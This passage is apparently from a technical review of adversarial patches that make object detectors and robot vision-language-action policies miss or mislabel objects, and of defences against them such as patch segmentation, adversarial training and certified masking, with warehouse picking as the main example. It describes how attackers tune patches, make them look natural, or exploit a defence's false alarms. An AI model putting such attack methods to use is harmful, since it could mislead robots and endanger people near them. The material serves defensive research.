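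In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, the computed decals made four detectors miss 2.9% to 6.8% of the vehicles they would otherwise have found. Ordinary decals of the same size caused a third to nine tenths as many misses, depending on the detector and the patch.

Many of these tests still use old detectors, such as YOLOv3 (2018), which Woo and Lee attacked, and the even older RetinaNet. Newer detectors often use transformers, networks that compare all parts of an image through attention. The road-sign benchmark included one of these, DINO, but used digital patches. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that patches made for convolutional detectors can also mislead transformer classifiers on digital images. It calls for printed tests and for tests on newer detectors such as RF-DETR.

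Open-vocabulary models, which look for whatever a written description names, have had even less physical testing. Shrestha and colleagues attacked one called CLIPSeg, but only in simulation. With the description "a car", an ordinary decal made the model miss 32.6% of the vehicles it had found before. A patch that could use any colour a screen can show raised this to 56.2%, and one limited to printable colours raised it to 43.3%. Restricting the patch to printable colours therefore removed more than half of the effect it added beyond the ordinary decal's.

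No published study appears to have tested a printed patch on an open-vocabulary detector. The nearest physical evidence comes from robots that act directly on images. OpenVLA, like open-vocabulary detectors, is built from transformers, and a printed patch made it fail most of its attempts in a trial by Wang and colleagues.

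## Finding the patch and removing it from the image

Many defences use software to search the camera image for a patch and blank that area before the image reaches the detector. An operator can add this step without retraining the detector. A patch can also stop the detector from finding objects the patch doesn't touch, so blanking it can restore detections elsewhere in the scene.

### How easily software finds printed patches

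Braunegg and colleagues point out that patterns tend to be conspicuous if they still work when the angle and lighting change. They used their *APRICOT* photographs to test how well software could find such patterns.

A Faster R-CNN detector can be trained to draw boxes around patches, using ordinary photographs with patches pasted in. One such detector reached an average precision of 0.94 on printed patches. Another version, trained on patches of random noise, did almost as well, so the detectors seem to have learned to spot bright, busy shapes rather than anything specific to an attack. That helps against new attacks, but it also causes false alarms on harmless objects. The false alarms with high scores came mostly from colourful objects with a lot of texture.

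Both versions had also been trained to recognise everyday objects. Without that training, the scores fell to 0.74 for the version trained on adversarial patches and 0.48 for the one trained on noise. A warehouse might likewise reduce false alarms by training the patch finder on its own products.

Braunegg and colleagues also tried methods that need few or no examples of patches. One method repeats the detector's last step with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the class changes. It separated false detections from ordinary ones well, but an attack that hides an object leaves no box to check. Another method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a small piece of an image and rebuilds it. When trained on ordinary images, it rebuilds patches badly, but it also has trouble with foliage.

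### Marking the pixels and completing the shape

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) presents SAC, a method that finds the patch in two steps. In the first, a small network called a segmenter estimates whether each pixel belongs to a patch. The researchers trained it on about 50,000 images with patches, then repeatedly computed new patches to mislead the segmenter itself and trained it on those.

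An attacker may still make the segmenter miss part of the patch, so the second step completes the shape. The software assumes that the patch is a square with one of a few possible side lengths *s*. It compares the marked pixels with every such square in the image and blanks each square for which

$$\frac{d}{s^2} \le \gamma$$

Here *d* is the number of pixels where the marking and the square disagree, and γ is the largest share of disagreement the software accepts.

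Suppose a patch measures 10 by 10 pixels, and the segmenter marks 70 of its 100 pixels and 5 pixels outside it. The disagreement is 30 + 5 = 35 pixels, or 35%. If the limit γ is 40%, SAC blanks the whole patch, including the 30 pixels that the segmenter missed. If the 70 marked pixels are spread evenly, a square one column to the side contains 63 of them and disagrees on 37 + 12 = 49 pixels, so it doesn't qualify. With γ at 50%, it would qualify, and SAC would also blank part of the scene beside the patch. SAC therefore starts with a strict limit and loosens it only until some square qualifies.

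This step always covers the whole patch if the segmenter's errors stay within the limit. But nothing guarantees that they will, so SAC is not a certified defence.

The table gives results for Faster R-CNN on 1,000 everyday photographs with patches of 100 by 100 pixels. Detection scores in the table and below are mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Defence | No patch | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
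|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Smoothing of irregular areas | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

In the adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the patch against the defence and the detector together. SAC's yes-or-no decisions have no usable gradient, so the researchers treated most of them as if they passed the gradient through unchanged. Compression and smoothing lost most of their benefit under this attack, but SAC lost only one point. Most of this resistance came from training the segmenter against attacks on itself. Without that training or the completion step, the score under adaptive attack was 18.7. The training raised it to 40.5, and adding the completion step raised it to 44.0.

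For printed patches, Liu and colleagues trained a segmenter on *APRICOT* photographs and tested it on 138 others showing different patches. The detector reported the attacker's chosen object in 11 of the 138 photographs (7.97%) without the segmenter and in 3 (2.17%) with it. These counts are small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Other signs of a patch

Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), a 2019 method, detects areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. This works on finely speckled patches, but attackers who plan to print a patch already add a smoothness term to the loss, which also makes the patch harder for LGS to detect.

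Jedi, from 2023, looks for areas with unusually high information content, or entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

In the simplest version, *p*ᵢ is the share of pixels in a small area that have brightness *i*. Cardboard of a single brightness has an entropy of 0 bits, and an area with equal shares of 256 brightness levels has 8 bits. A barcode that is half black and half white has 1 bit, so it should not look suspicious by this measure, although its sharp edges could trigger LGS. A detailed photograph on a food packet could have as much entropy as a patch.

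*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for areas that don't match their surroundings. One part of a wall helps predict the part next to it, but not a patch stuck to the wall. PAD measures this as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one area reduces the uncertainty about its neighbour. It also recompresses the image at several quality levels, because areas from different sources change by different amounts. This second test is weaker for printed patches, since the camera records the patch and the scene together. A general-purpose segmentation model then outlines everything in view, and PAD blanks any outlined region if at least half of it has been flagged as suspicious.

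PAD needs no examples of patches. It reduced the attack's success rate on *APRICOT* photographs to 2.27%, about the same as SAC, which was trained on photographs from that collection.

In *NAPGuard*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead trained an object detector, with "patch" as its only class, to find patches that resemble ordinary pictures. During training, they sharpened fine detail across the image so that the surroundings looked more like the patch. In use, the software blurs areas rich in natural features to make the adversarial pattern stand out. They report an average gain of 60 points in average precision over earlier methods at finding natural-looking patches.

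Other methods rely on reconstruction, as the autoencoder in the *APRICOT* tests did. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) presented NutNet in *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*. NutNet splits the image into pieces and blanks those its network can't rebuild properly. They trained the network to rebuild only ordinary images well, because one that could rebuild anything would also rebuild the patch. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to locate the patch and paint over it.

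### The same test for all of them

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared nine such methods on images of people, with patches computed against 11 detectors. The table shows seven of them, scored by average precision for people. The last column gives the lowest score in the main comparison, which left out some patches that the researchers tested separately.

| Defence | Main cue | No patch | With patches, average | With patches, lowest |
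|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 92.7 | 30.7 | Not given |
| LGS | Irregularity | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Jedi | Entropy | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| SAC | Learned from patches | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| PAD | Mismatch with surroundings | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Learned from patches | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| NutNet | Reconstruction | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| DIFFender | Reconstruction | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 |

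PAD, NAPGuard and NutNet have almost the same average, but NutNet's lowest score is much better. NAPGuard had an advantage because its training data included patches from several of the attack methods used in the test.

SAC did less well here than in its own paper, probably because its segmenter was trained on noise-like patches. In one of the separate tests, SAC scored 4.2 against a patch designed for clothing. The score rose to 71.3 after the researchers retrained SAC on a wider range of patches, which still didn't include the clothing patch. Operators of a trained patch finder therefore have to keep adding new kinds of patch to its training data.

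Some methods are too slow for robots. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, while an arm that makes 1,000 picks an hour has 3.6 seconds for each pick. SAC and NutNet each took less than a tenth of a second, and SAC was the fastest. That is fast enough for most picking, but a delay of a tenth of a second adds 15 cm to the stopping distance of a mobile robot travelling at 1.5 m/s. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) suggests running a fast method on every image and a slow one on a sample, then using what the slow method catches to update the fast one.

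*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* also contradicts SAC's good result under adaptive attack. It found SAC easy to bypass with the same adaptive attack used in SAC's own paper. Its patches were made to hide people, which may make them harder for SAC's segmenter to recognise. LGS was also vulnerable to smoother patches. Jedi was more resistant because lowering a patch's entropy also weakens the patch.

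PAD's results changed least under adaptive attack, partly because an attacker can't easily use gradients through its segmentation model. This makes a successful patch harder to compute but doesn't prove that none exists. In a separate test on 540 photographs of printed patches, several other methods overtook PAD because it tended to mistake people for patches.

Results on one kind of scene may not carry over to another. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), NAPGuard's average precision at finding patches was 99.5 on the dataset it was trained on and between 43 and 58 on four others. It often missed the patch or drew too small a box around it. PAD mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches. A warehouse differs from street photographs at least as much as those datasets differ from one another, so a warehouse operator can't rely on the published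 scores.

### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

An attacker can avoid many of these cues by making the patch look natural. *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* describes how to do this with an image generator, which can produce a patch that looks like a dog. The attacker searches the images the generator can produce for one that misleads the detector, rather than adjusting each pixel freely.

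Jing and colleagues tested three kinds of patch on Faster R-CNN, which scored 96.1 on the same images without a patch. The table shows their average result for each kind.

| Defence | Noise patches | Printable patches | Natural-looking patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 55.9 | 65.2 |
| LGS | 96.0 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Jedi | 94.2 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 82.7 | 66.4 |
| PAD | 96.3 | 87.1 | 83.5 |

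All four defences removed the noise almost perfectly, but only PAD helped much against natural-looking patches. SAC located at most 1.3% of the patches for five of the six natural-looking designs.

Researchers disagree about why natural-looking patches are harder to find. Wu and colleagues think that the fine detail in these patches resembles the surroundings. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and other patches. It attributes the difficulty to the greater variety among natural-looking patches, because a defence that has learned to find some of them may not recognise the rest.

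Natural-looking patches can be less effective. In the 2025 comparison, undefended detectors scored 71 to 73 against two kinds of natural-looking patch and 34 to 44 against three other kinds. SAC didn't help against the natural-looking patches, but even with SAC, the score against the strongest of the others rose only to 52, so an attacker would still have hidden more people with a conspicuous patch.

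In Jing and colleagues' tests, natural-looking patches were slightly stronger than printable ones against at least one detector, YOLOv5, even without a defence. With the SAC defence in place, YOLOv5 averaged 39 with natural-looking patches and 77 with printable ones.

Patches that look like a dog or a piece of fruit are hard to notice on packaging, because such pictures are normal on a box. Researchers have also made adversarial patches that look like QR codes, according to *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026). If an operator set the patch finder to ignore codes to reduce false alarms, an attacker could use one of these patches to avoid detection.

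### Packaging that looks like a patch

A shipping label resembles a patch because it is a separate rectangle with sharp edges, and what is printed on it can't be predicted from the cardboard around it. A method like PAD could therefore blank the label, and a detector trained to find bright, busy shapes could do the same to a logo.

None of these experiments measured false alarms on warehouse goods. The closest evidence is the drop in scores on images without patches, which ranged from almost nothing for SAC and NAPGuard to about six points for LGS and DIFFender. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that LGS and NutNet tend to mistake the background for a patch.

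Those scores may understate the problem for a warehouse because they measure only how well the detector finds people. If software blanks a poster behind a pedestrian, the score doesn't change. But on a shelf of packaged goods, a bright printed rectangle is often the object the robot has to recognise.

Even a low false-alarm rate would affect many packages. Robin handles 5 million packages a day, so a patch finder that wrongly blanked part of the image for one package in a thousand would do so 5,000 times a day. An operator could measure the rate before installing a defence by testing it on images of ordinary stock and counting how often it blanks a label, logo or barcode.

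An attacker could also exploit the false alarms. A busy pattern that doesn't affect the detector might still cause the defence to blank out an item, so the attacker wouldn't need the detector's weights.

### What removal can't restore

Even a perfect patch finder leaves a blank area where the patch was, so tests with control patches of random noise give a rough idea of the best result that removal could achieve. In tests by Thys and colleagues, the detector still found most people when the patch was random noise, so removal could have restored most detections but not all. In Na and colleagues' digital tests, Faster R-CNN missed most snacks even with random noise, so removal might have helped little. On their real shelf, where noise barely affected YOLOv5, removal could have worked very well. These are only estimates, because a black square may affect a detector differently from noise.

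Removal is better suited to defending against attacks that create false detections, because there may be no real object under the patch. In the 2025 comparison, both PAD and NutNet eliminated the false detections of people on all six detectors tested.

However, Liu and colleagues found that detectors sometimes mistook the black squares SAC puts over patches for a television, a traffic light or a suitcase. They suggest training the detector on images with random black squares to prevent this.

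The loss matters most when a robot has to tell similar products apart. Suppose two shampoos come in bottles that differ only in a printed strip, and a patch covers the strip. After removal, the detector still finds a bottle, with an object score of 0.90, but cannot distinguish between the two products. If each product gets a class score of 0.50, multiplying the object and class scores gives 0.45. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so the software discards the box and the bottle stays undetected.

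Filling the gap with a generated picture can't solve this problem, because the generator can't recover what was on the strip and might produce a convincing label for the wrong shampoo. In person-detection tests, filling the removed areas with black, grey or generated content made little overall difference to the detector's score.

Liu and colleagues point out that the software can also use the patch's location to raise an alarm. A picking system could then set the bottle aside for a person, or turn it so that another side faces the camera.

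## Training against patches and proving resistance to them

Methods that erase a patch must first find it. An operator can instead train the detector to be less affected by patches, or run it on many partly blanked copies of each image. Only the blanking method has a proof of resistance, and that proof covers only hiding attacks.

### Training on the worst patch

In adversarial training, software computes patches against a detector while the detector is still learning, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error they cause:

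$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{p}\; L_d\big(f_{\theta}(A(p,x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *θ* is the detector's weights, *x* is a training image with correct boxes *y*, and *A(p, x)* is that image with patch *p* in it. The error *L*ᵈ is high when the detector misses boxes or gets them wrong. If three possible patches would cause errors of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 on an image, training adjusts *θ* to reduce the 1.4.

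The software can't try every patch, so it improves one for a few rounds, as an attacker would, and trains on the result. It has to repeat this at every training step, because a patch that was harmful to the old weights may be harmless to the new ones. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, worked out what this would cost with a method originally made for classifiers. For an image with *n* objects, *k* rounds and *t* trial positions per round, the number of passes through the network is

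$$n \times k \times (1+t)$$

With five objects, ten rounds and four positions, one training step takes 250 passes, compared with one in ordinary training. The PBCAT method also takes only one, because a single pass updates both the weights and the patch. Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT still took 44 hours on eight graphics processors.

The search for training patches finds strong ones, but not necessarily the strongest, so a detector that resists all of them may still fail against another.

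### Road signs

For their road-sign benchmark, Hingun and colleagues also trained each of their three detectors on patches at random positions. The table gives the share of signs that the ordinary and patch-trained detectors missed or misclassified in the benchmark's 100-class version.

| Patches on the sign | Faster R-CNN: ordinary | Faster R-CNN: trained | YOLOF: ordinary | YOLOF: trained | DINO: ordinary | DINO: trained |
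|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 3.1% | 18.5% | 21.0% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| One, 25 × 25 cm | 15.4% | 3.8% | 33.7% | 22.5% | 32.0% | 1.8% |
| One, 25 × 50 cm | 22.4% | 6.1% | 42.7% | 27.1% | 35.4% | 1.2% |
| Two, 25 × 50 cm | 50.0% | 13.9% | 72.8% | 57.7% | 62.8% | 3.6% |

Training removed almost all the effect of the smallest patch, but YOLOF still failed on more than half of the signs with two large patches. It is unclear how training affects accuracy on clean images. The paper's conclusion reports a drop of about 5 points of mean average precision, yet in the 100-class results all three trained detectors scored slightly or clearly higher than the ordinary ones.

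Oddly, after training against patches, DINO recognised signs better with a patch than without one. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had adapted too closely to the patches it saw in training. It may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign. If so, training against attacks that hide signs could make it easier to create false ones, for example with a patch on a blank wall, but the benchmark didn't test this.

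Hingun and colleagues also tried stronger attacks, using the simpler version with 11 groups of signs. One small patch shared by all signs of a type succeeded against the trained Faster R-CNN on 5.1% of signs, and a separate patch computed for each sign succeeded on 16.0%. Patches made to attack other models succeeded on at most 7.0%. The researchers tentatively concluded that the resistance was real, but called for more research because the result surprised them.

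The defence did worse in the simple test, which used clean drawings of signs in perfect light. The small patch succeeded against the trained Faster R-CNN on 43.9% of these signs, and two large patches on 98.8%. A picking cell with steady light and one known product may be closer to this test than to a street. However, the drawings differ from the photographs used in training, which may have weakened the defence.

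### Everyday objects and people

PBCAT trains a detector on two kinds of disturbance at once. For about half the objects, it puts a patch at a random place inside the object's box, divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the 32 that most affect the error. It also adds faint noise to the whole image, changing each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255.

Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs with 80 classes of object and tested how well it detected people. All the attacks were adaptive, and they made the patches with Thys and colleagues' method. They also tested two computed clothing textures, which cover most of the body, on a simulated person. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100.

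| Defence | Photographs: no attack | Photographs: patch | Simulated person: no attack | Texture 1 | Texture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training on faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lost less than one point on clean photographs and more than doubled the score under the patch attack. The patch finders SAC and Jedi helped against patches but not against textures, because blanking out a texture leaves little of the person's clothing visible.

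Training on patches alone is not always enough. When Li and colleagues trained the detector only on square patches, it scored 35.4 against the patch attack, slightly below the detector with no defence. Adding the faint noise raised the score to 72.8, and choosing the most influential squares raised it to 77.6. It is unclear why patches alone worked for road signs but not here, though it may be because signs vary much less in shape than 80 classes of everyday objects.

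Larger training patches didn't reliably help either. In a separate comparison, doubling their width lowered the score against patches from 78.3 to 63.4 and against the first texture from 50.8 to 24.6, so an operator who expects large patches can't simply train on them. The researchers suspect that a large patch hides too much of an object for the detector to learn from what remains.

The results also vary between detectors. Under the patch attack, PBCAT raised the score of FCOS, another convolutional detector, only from 53.9 to 58.0, but it raised the score of DN-DETR, which uses a transformer, from 2.4 to 56.3. Li and colleagues didn't test YOLO detectors, because their method starts from a network already trained against faint noise, and no such network was available for YOLO. YOLO was the target in most of the experiments on shelves and robot arms.

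An attacker who doesn't know about the training does worse. Two kinds of patch computed against the ordinary Faster R-CNN reduced its score to 31.7 and 54.4, but the PBCAT detector scored 90.9 and 86.3 against the same patches. The physical evidence is four videos of people in printed clothing. The PBCAT detector found the people in most frames, but the researchers don't report how many.

The main tests on people and signs measured missed or misclassified objects. They don't show whether training also stops a detector from reporting objects that aren't there, giving an object the wrong label an attacker chose, or getting an object's position wrong. These mistakes are the most likely to send a gripper to the wrong place.

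A later defence for self-driving cars, described in *AdROD* (2026), combines many versions of a detector, all generated by one network, so a patch has to hide an object from every version. The paper reports that the attack became harder as the patch had to fool more versions. Designing the patch to make the versions agree as well didn't strengthen the attack, because that aim conflicted with hiding the object. An attacker who knew the defence could still hide objects from the underlying detector.

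### Retraining a robot's image encoder

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack and a defence against it for robots that act directly on images. The attacker needs the weights of the image and text encoders, but not those of the language model behind them. The patch changes the encoder's representation of each image region as much as possible, and also changes how closely the regions match the words of the instruction.

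The defence retrains only the image encoder:

$$\min_{E}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert E(x)-E_0(x)\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert E(x_p)-E_0(x)\rVert^2$$

Here *E*₀ is the original encoder, *E* the retrained one, *x* a clean image and *x*ₚ the same image with a patch. The first term preserves the description of clean images, and the second moves the description of a patched image towards that of the clean one. Because the target is always the original description, the rest of the robot's policy needs no retraining. The software regularly restarts the patch from random colours so that the encoder is trained on many patterns.

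Xu and colleagues tested the defence on OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulation. They also used two older attacks, one that makes the robot's commands as wrong as possible and one that pushes the gripper in the wrong direction. The table shows their failure rates converted to task success rates.

| Patch in view | Object suite: original | Object suite: retrained | Four suites: original | Four suites: retrained |
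|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 82.7% | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Random noise | 60.8% | 84.0% | 53.3% | 72.9% |
| Embedding Disruption Patch Attack | 0% | 41.4% | 0% | 34.2% |
| Wrong commands | 7.5% | 41.2% | 2.6% | 21.7% |
| Wrong direction | 7.9% | 56.1% | 2.6% | 38.6% |

The retrained encoder made random noise almost harmless, with little loss on clean images. It also helped against the two attacks not used in its training, so the benefit doesn't depend on one attacker's objective. But with a computed patch in view, the robot still failed most of its tasks. It completed only 8.8% of the long tasks under the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack, compared with 51.0% without a patch.

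These figures may overstate how well the defence works. The paper's main text doesn't state whether the researchers recomputed the patches against the retrained encoder, as an attacker who knew about the retraining would. In both training and testing, every patch measured 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, about 5% of its area. The tests don't show how well the encoder resists larger patches or printed ones.

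A patch may also cover the object the robot needs. The encoder is then trained to describe something missing from the image, which Xu and colleagues warn could make the encoder worse. They tested the defence only on OpenVLA, which uses one camera. Without a defence, the attack made OpenVLA-OFT fail 65% of its tasks and π0 46%. These two policies use two cameras, and the researchers pasted a separate patch into each view, so a single printed patch might cause fewer failures.

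### Blanking the image until the patch is gone

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every patch within stated limits, not just the patches tested. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) describes one for object detectors, based on the fact that a patch's colours can't affect the result if the software blanks the whole patch.

ObjectSeeker doesn't need to know where the patch is. The software draws *k* vertical and *k* horizontal lines across the image at equal distances. For each line it makes two copies of the image, one with everything on one side blank and one with everything on the other side blank. That gives 4*k* copies, and the detector runs on each of them and on the original:

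$$\text{detector runs} = 4k + 1$$

Suppose an image is 400 pixels wide and high, and *k* is 3. The lines lie at 100, 200 and 300 pixels in each direction, which gives 12 masked copies and 13 runs. A bottle lies on its side between 120 and 280 pixels from the left, with a patch beside it between 310 and 340. The copy with everything to the right of 300 blank shows the whole bottle and none of the patch.

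If the patch is instead in the middle of the bottle, between 185 and 215 pixels, the line at 200 cuts through it, so neither of that line's copies removes the patch completely. The lines at 100 and 300 remove the patch only by removing the whole bottle. If the bottle is halfway up the image, the horizontal lines fail in the same way.

Using more lines solves this. With 30 in each direction, the lines are 13 pixels apart and one lies at pixel 182. Blanking everything to its right removes the patch, but the detector then has to recognise the bottle from 62 pixels of its 160-pixel width, or about two fifths. The detector has to run 121 times per image, as it did in Xiang and colleagues' main tests.

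The detector will usually find an object in many of the copies, so the software has to merge the boxes. It keeps every box from the original image and drops any box from a masked copy that lies more than 60% inside an original box of the same class. It then groups the remaining boxes that largely overlap and replaces each group with one box covering them all.

### Why no choice of colours can hide a certified object

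The proof considers one possible patch position at a time:

1. Choose a masked copy in which the patch is entirely blank. This copy looks the same whatever colours the attacker chose, so the detector's output on it is also the same.
2. Suppose the detector finds part of the object in this copy. The resulting box always enters the merging step.
3. The attacker may control the boxes from the original image and from copies where the patch is still visible. But the software drops the good box only if another box of the same class covers most of it, and that other box then usually covers part of the object too.
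4. Grouping boxes only makes them larger, so it can't uncover the object.
5. Repeat this for every position where the patch could lie. If every position passes, no patch of that size and shape can hide the object.

The third step needs a calculation, because the good box may extend beyond the object. If *m* is the area of the good box, *u* the part of it outside the object, and *o* the area of the object, the final box covers more than this share of the object:

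$$\frac{0.6\,m-u}{o}$$

If an object has area 100 and a good box has area 50, with 5 of that 50 outside the object, the share is (30 − 5)/100, or 25%. If 35 of the 50 were outside, the result would be negative and the proof would guarantee nothing.

In the main tests, Xiang and colleagues counted an object as certified if this share was above zero. Certification therefore guarantees that, for that object in that image and one patch of a stated size and shape, the output contains a box of the right class that covers at least a tiny part of the object.

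Checking the guarantee requires the correct box and the image without a patch. Researchers have both for a labelled test set, but a working robot doesn't. The robot can still run the defence and benefit from it, but it can't check whether the guarantee holds for the item in front of it.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The proof doesn't cover creating attacks because the software keeps every box from the original image, including false ones. The masked copies may add more false boxes, since the patch remains visible in many of them. The guarantee also doesn't rule out a second box with the wrong class on the same object. A picking arm could receive one box labelled "shampoo" and another labelled "glass jar" for a single bottle, and the proof doesn't establish which label is correct.

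The guarantee also does not ensure an accurate position. Xiang and colleagues point out that a box around the entire image would satisfy it. Even an accurate box may cover only the visible part of the object. In the example, a box around the first 62 pixels of the bottle is centred 49 pixels to the left of the bottle's centre. If each pixel covers 1 mm, a gripper aimed at the centre of the box is about 5 cm off.

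Detecting a person somewhere in view may be enough for a mobile robot to slow down, but a picking arm must find a place to put its suction cups.

Another version by Xiang and colleagues also limits the size of the box, and guarantees that the area shared by the box and the object is more than half of the total area they cover. A box of the right size could still be off by almost a third of its width. This version certified 48.3% of objects with one detector and 34.9% with another on the easier of two photograph collections, but only for patches far from the object.

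### Certified rates and running cost

The main tests used the YOLO detector YOLOR and a Mask R-CNN detector built on a transformer called Swin. The patch was a square covering 1% of the image. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels where each pixel covers 1 mm, the patch would be about 14 cm wide, roughly the size of a shipping label. The VOC photo collection has 20 classes of object, and COCO has 80.

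| Detector and photographs | Average precision without a patch: ordinary → defended | Certified, patch far away | Certified, patch nearby | Certified, patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, VOC | 94.3 → 92.9 | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Swin, VOC | 93.9 → 92.6 | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| YOLOR, COCO | 70.3 → 69.3 | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| Swin, COCO | 69.6 → 68.9 | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

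The defence lowers accuracy on clean images by about one point. The certified rates are minimums, so with a rate of 18.0%, an attacker may still be unable to hide some of the other 82% of objects. The researchers set the detectors to find 80% of VOC objects and 60% of COCO objects without a patch, which limited how many they could certify.

The last column matters most for picking, because a parcel's sender would put the patch on the parcel. Its rates are the lowest, partly because almost half of the objects in COCO are smaller than the patch, which can cover them completely, leaving nothing to detect. Parcels seen from directly above usually fill more of the image, so the rate might be higher in a picking cell, but nobody appears to have measured it there.

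Larger patches lowered the certified rate when they lay on the object, but the rate barely changed when they lay elsewhere, even if they covered 10% of the image. Patch shape had little effect. For rectangular patches on the object, the rate stayed between 16.8% and 21.3% across width-to-height ratios from 1:16 to 16:1.

An attacker can easily print a second patch, and two patches are much harder to defend against because the software has to combine masks in pairs. In a small test with two patches of 0.5% each, the certified rate was 51.7% when the patches were far from the object and 5.1% when they lay on it. Xiang and colleagues checked only a sample of the possible positions, so these figures are estimates rather than proofs.

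The proof holds for a patch of any colours, so printing and lighting don't weaken it. Because it also covers patterns that no printer could produce, the actual rate of protection against printed patches may be higher than the certified rate.

Running time is the main obstacle. If one run takes 20 ms, 121 runs in sequence take 2.4 seconds, which is two thirds of the time a picking robot has for each item at 1,000 picks an hour. A mobile robot at 1.5 m/s would travel 3.6 m before it had a result. The runs are independent, so several processors can share them. Xiang and colleagues report that eight graphics processors made the defence 6.6 times as fast, and that with further optimisations it took 40 ms per image. That is fast enough for either robot, but few operators would install eight processors for each camera.

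DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defence, takes about twice as long as the detector alone. With YOLOR on VOC, it certified 12.0% of objects when the patch was on the object and 32.7% when the patch was far away. The guarantee does not cover the object's class. DetectorGuard raises an alarm instead of restoring the missing box, and it did so falsely on 5.2% of clean images.

Li and colleagues left certified methods out of their comparison because they said these work only for tiny changes and take too long. But the two methods they cite protect against faint changes to the whole image, not against patches, so only the objection about time clearly applies to ObjectSeeker.

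PatchCURE (2024) aims to improve certified resistance, accuracy and computational efficiency together. MRCert (2026) aims to certify results after deployment, for images that may already contain a patch. A robot could use such a certificate to decide whether to trust a particular result, which it can't do with ObjectSeeker's test-set rates. Methods made for classifiers would need further work before they could protect a picking arm, which needs objects' positions as well as their labels.

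## Second views, other sensors and checks on the pick

A wrong camera reading does no harm until the robot acts on it, so the robot can first look again from another angle or compare the image with data from a different sensor. After the pick, it can check what it is holding. Researchers have tested extra views against patches, but mostly in simulation. Most checks on the pick are standard engineering practice, and the patch experiments described so far did not include them.

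### Why five looks are not five separate chances

The simplest second view is another image from the same camera. On Na and colleagues' shelf, patches hid snacks in 69.1% of frames. If a robot took five looks, needed only one detection, and each look were independent of the others, the chance of missing the item every time would be

0.691⁵ = 0.158, or 15.8%

But successive frames of a motionless shelf are almost identical, so a patch that works in one usually works in the next. As a simple model, suppose each look after the first repeats the previous result with probability *r* and is otherwise independent. If *q* is the chance that a single look misses the item, the chance that all *n* looks miss it is

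$$q\,\big(r+(1-r)\,q\big)^{\,n-1}$$

| Probability that a look repeats the previous result | Chance that all five looks miss the item |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 35.3% |
| 90% | 60.9% |
| 100% | 69.1% |

Five frames from an ordinary video camera span less than a fifth of a second, so they probably belong near the bottom of the table.

Differences between products also reduce the benefit of repeated looks. If a patch hides three snacks in 95% of looks and two others in 30%, the average is 69%. Even if the looks at each snack were independent, five looks would all miss the snack 46.5% of the time on average, because the three vulnerable snacks would stay hidden in most attempts.

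The chance of an error also depends on how the system combines the looks. Many systems ignore a detection unless it appears in most frames, which filters out random errors. But this patch works in most looks, so requiring three detections in five independent looks would raise the chance of missing the item from 69.1% for a single look to 82.5%. Accepting a single detection avoids this increase but makes false objects more likely. The shelf patches created false snacks in 24.0% of frames, and at that rate at least one of five independent looks would contain a false snack 74.6% of the time.

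### Moving the camera to find a better view

A robot can make its looks less alike by moving the camera. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, trained two networks to do this. The first combines each new image with a memory of the earlier ones and identifies what is in view. The second uses the memory to choose the next camera movement:

$$(\hat{y}_t,\,b_t)=f(o_t,\,b_{t-1}) \qquad\qquad a_t\sim\pi(b_t)$$

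Here *o* is the image, *b* the memory, *ŷ* the answer and *a* the movement. In their theoretical analysis, a well-trained system chooses the view expected to reduce its uncertainty most. For example, suppose the software gives equal probability to "shampoo" and "glass jar", which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If a view from the left would probably change the split to 90 to 10, leaving 0.47 bits, and a view from the right would change it to 60 to 40, leaving 0.97 bits, the camera moves left.

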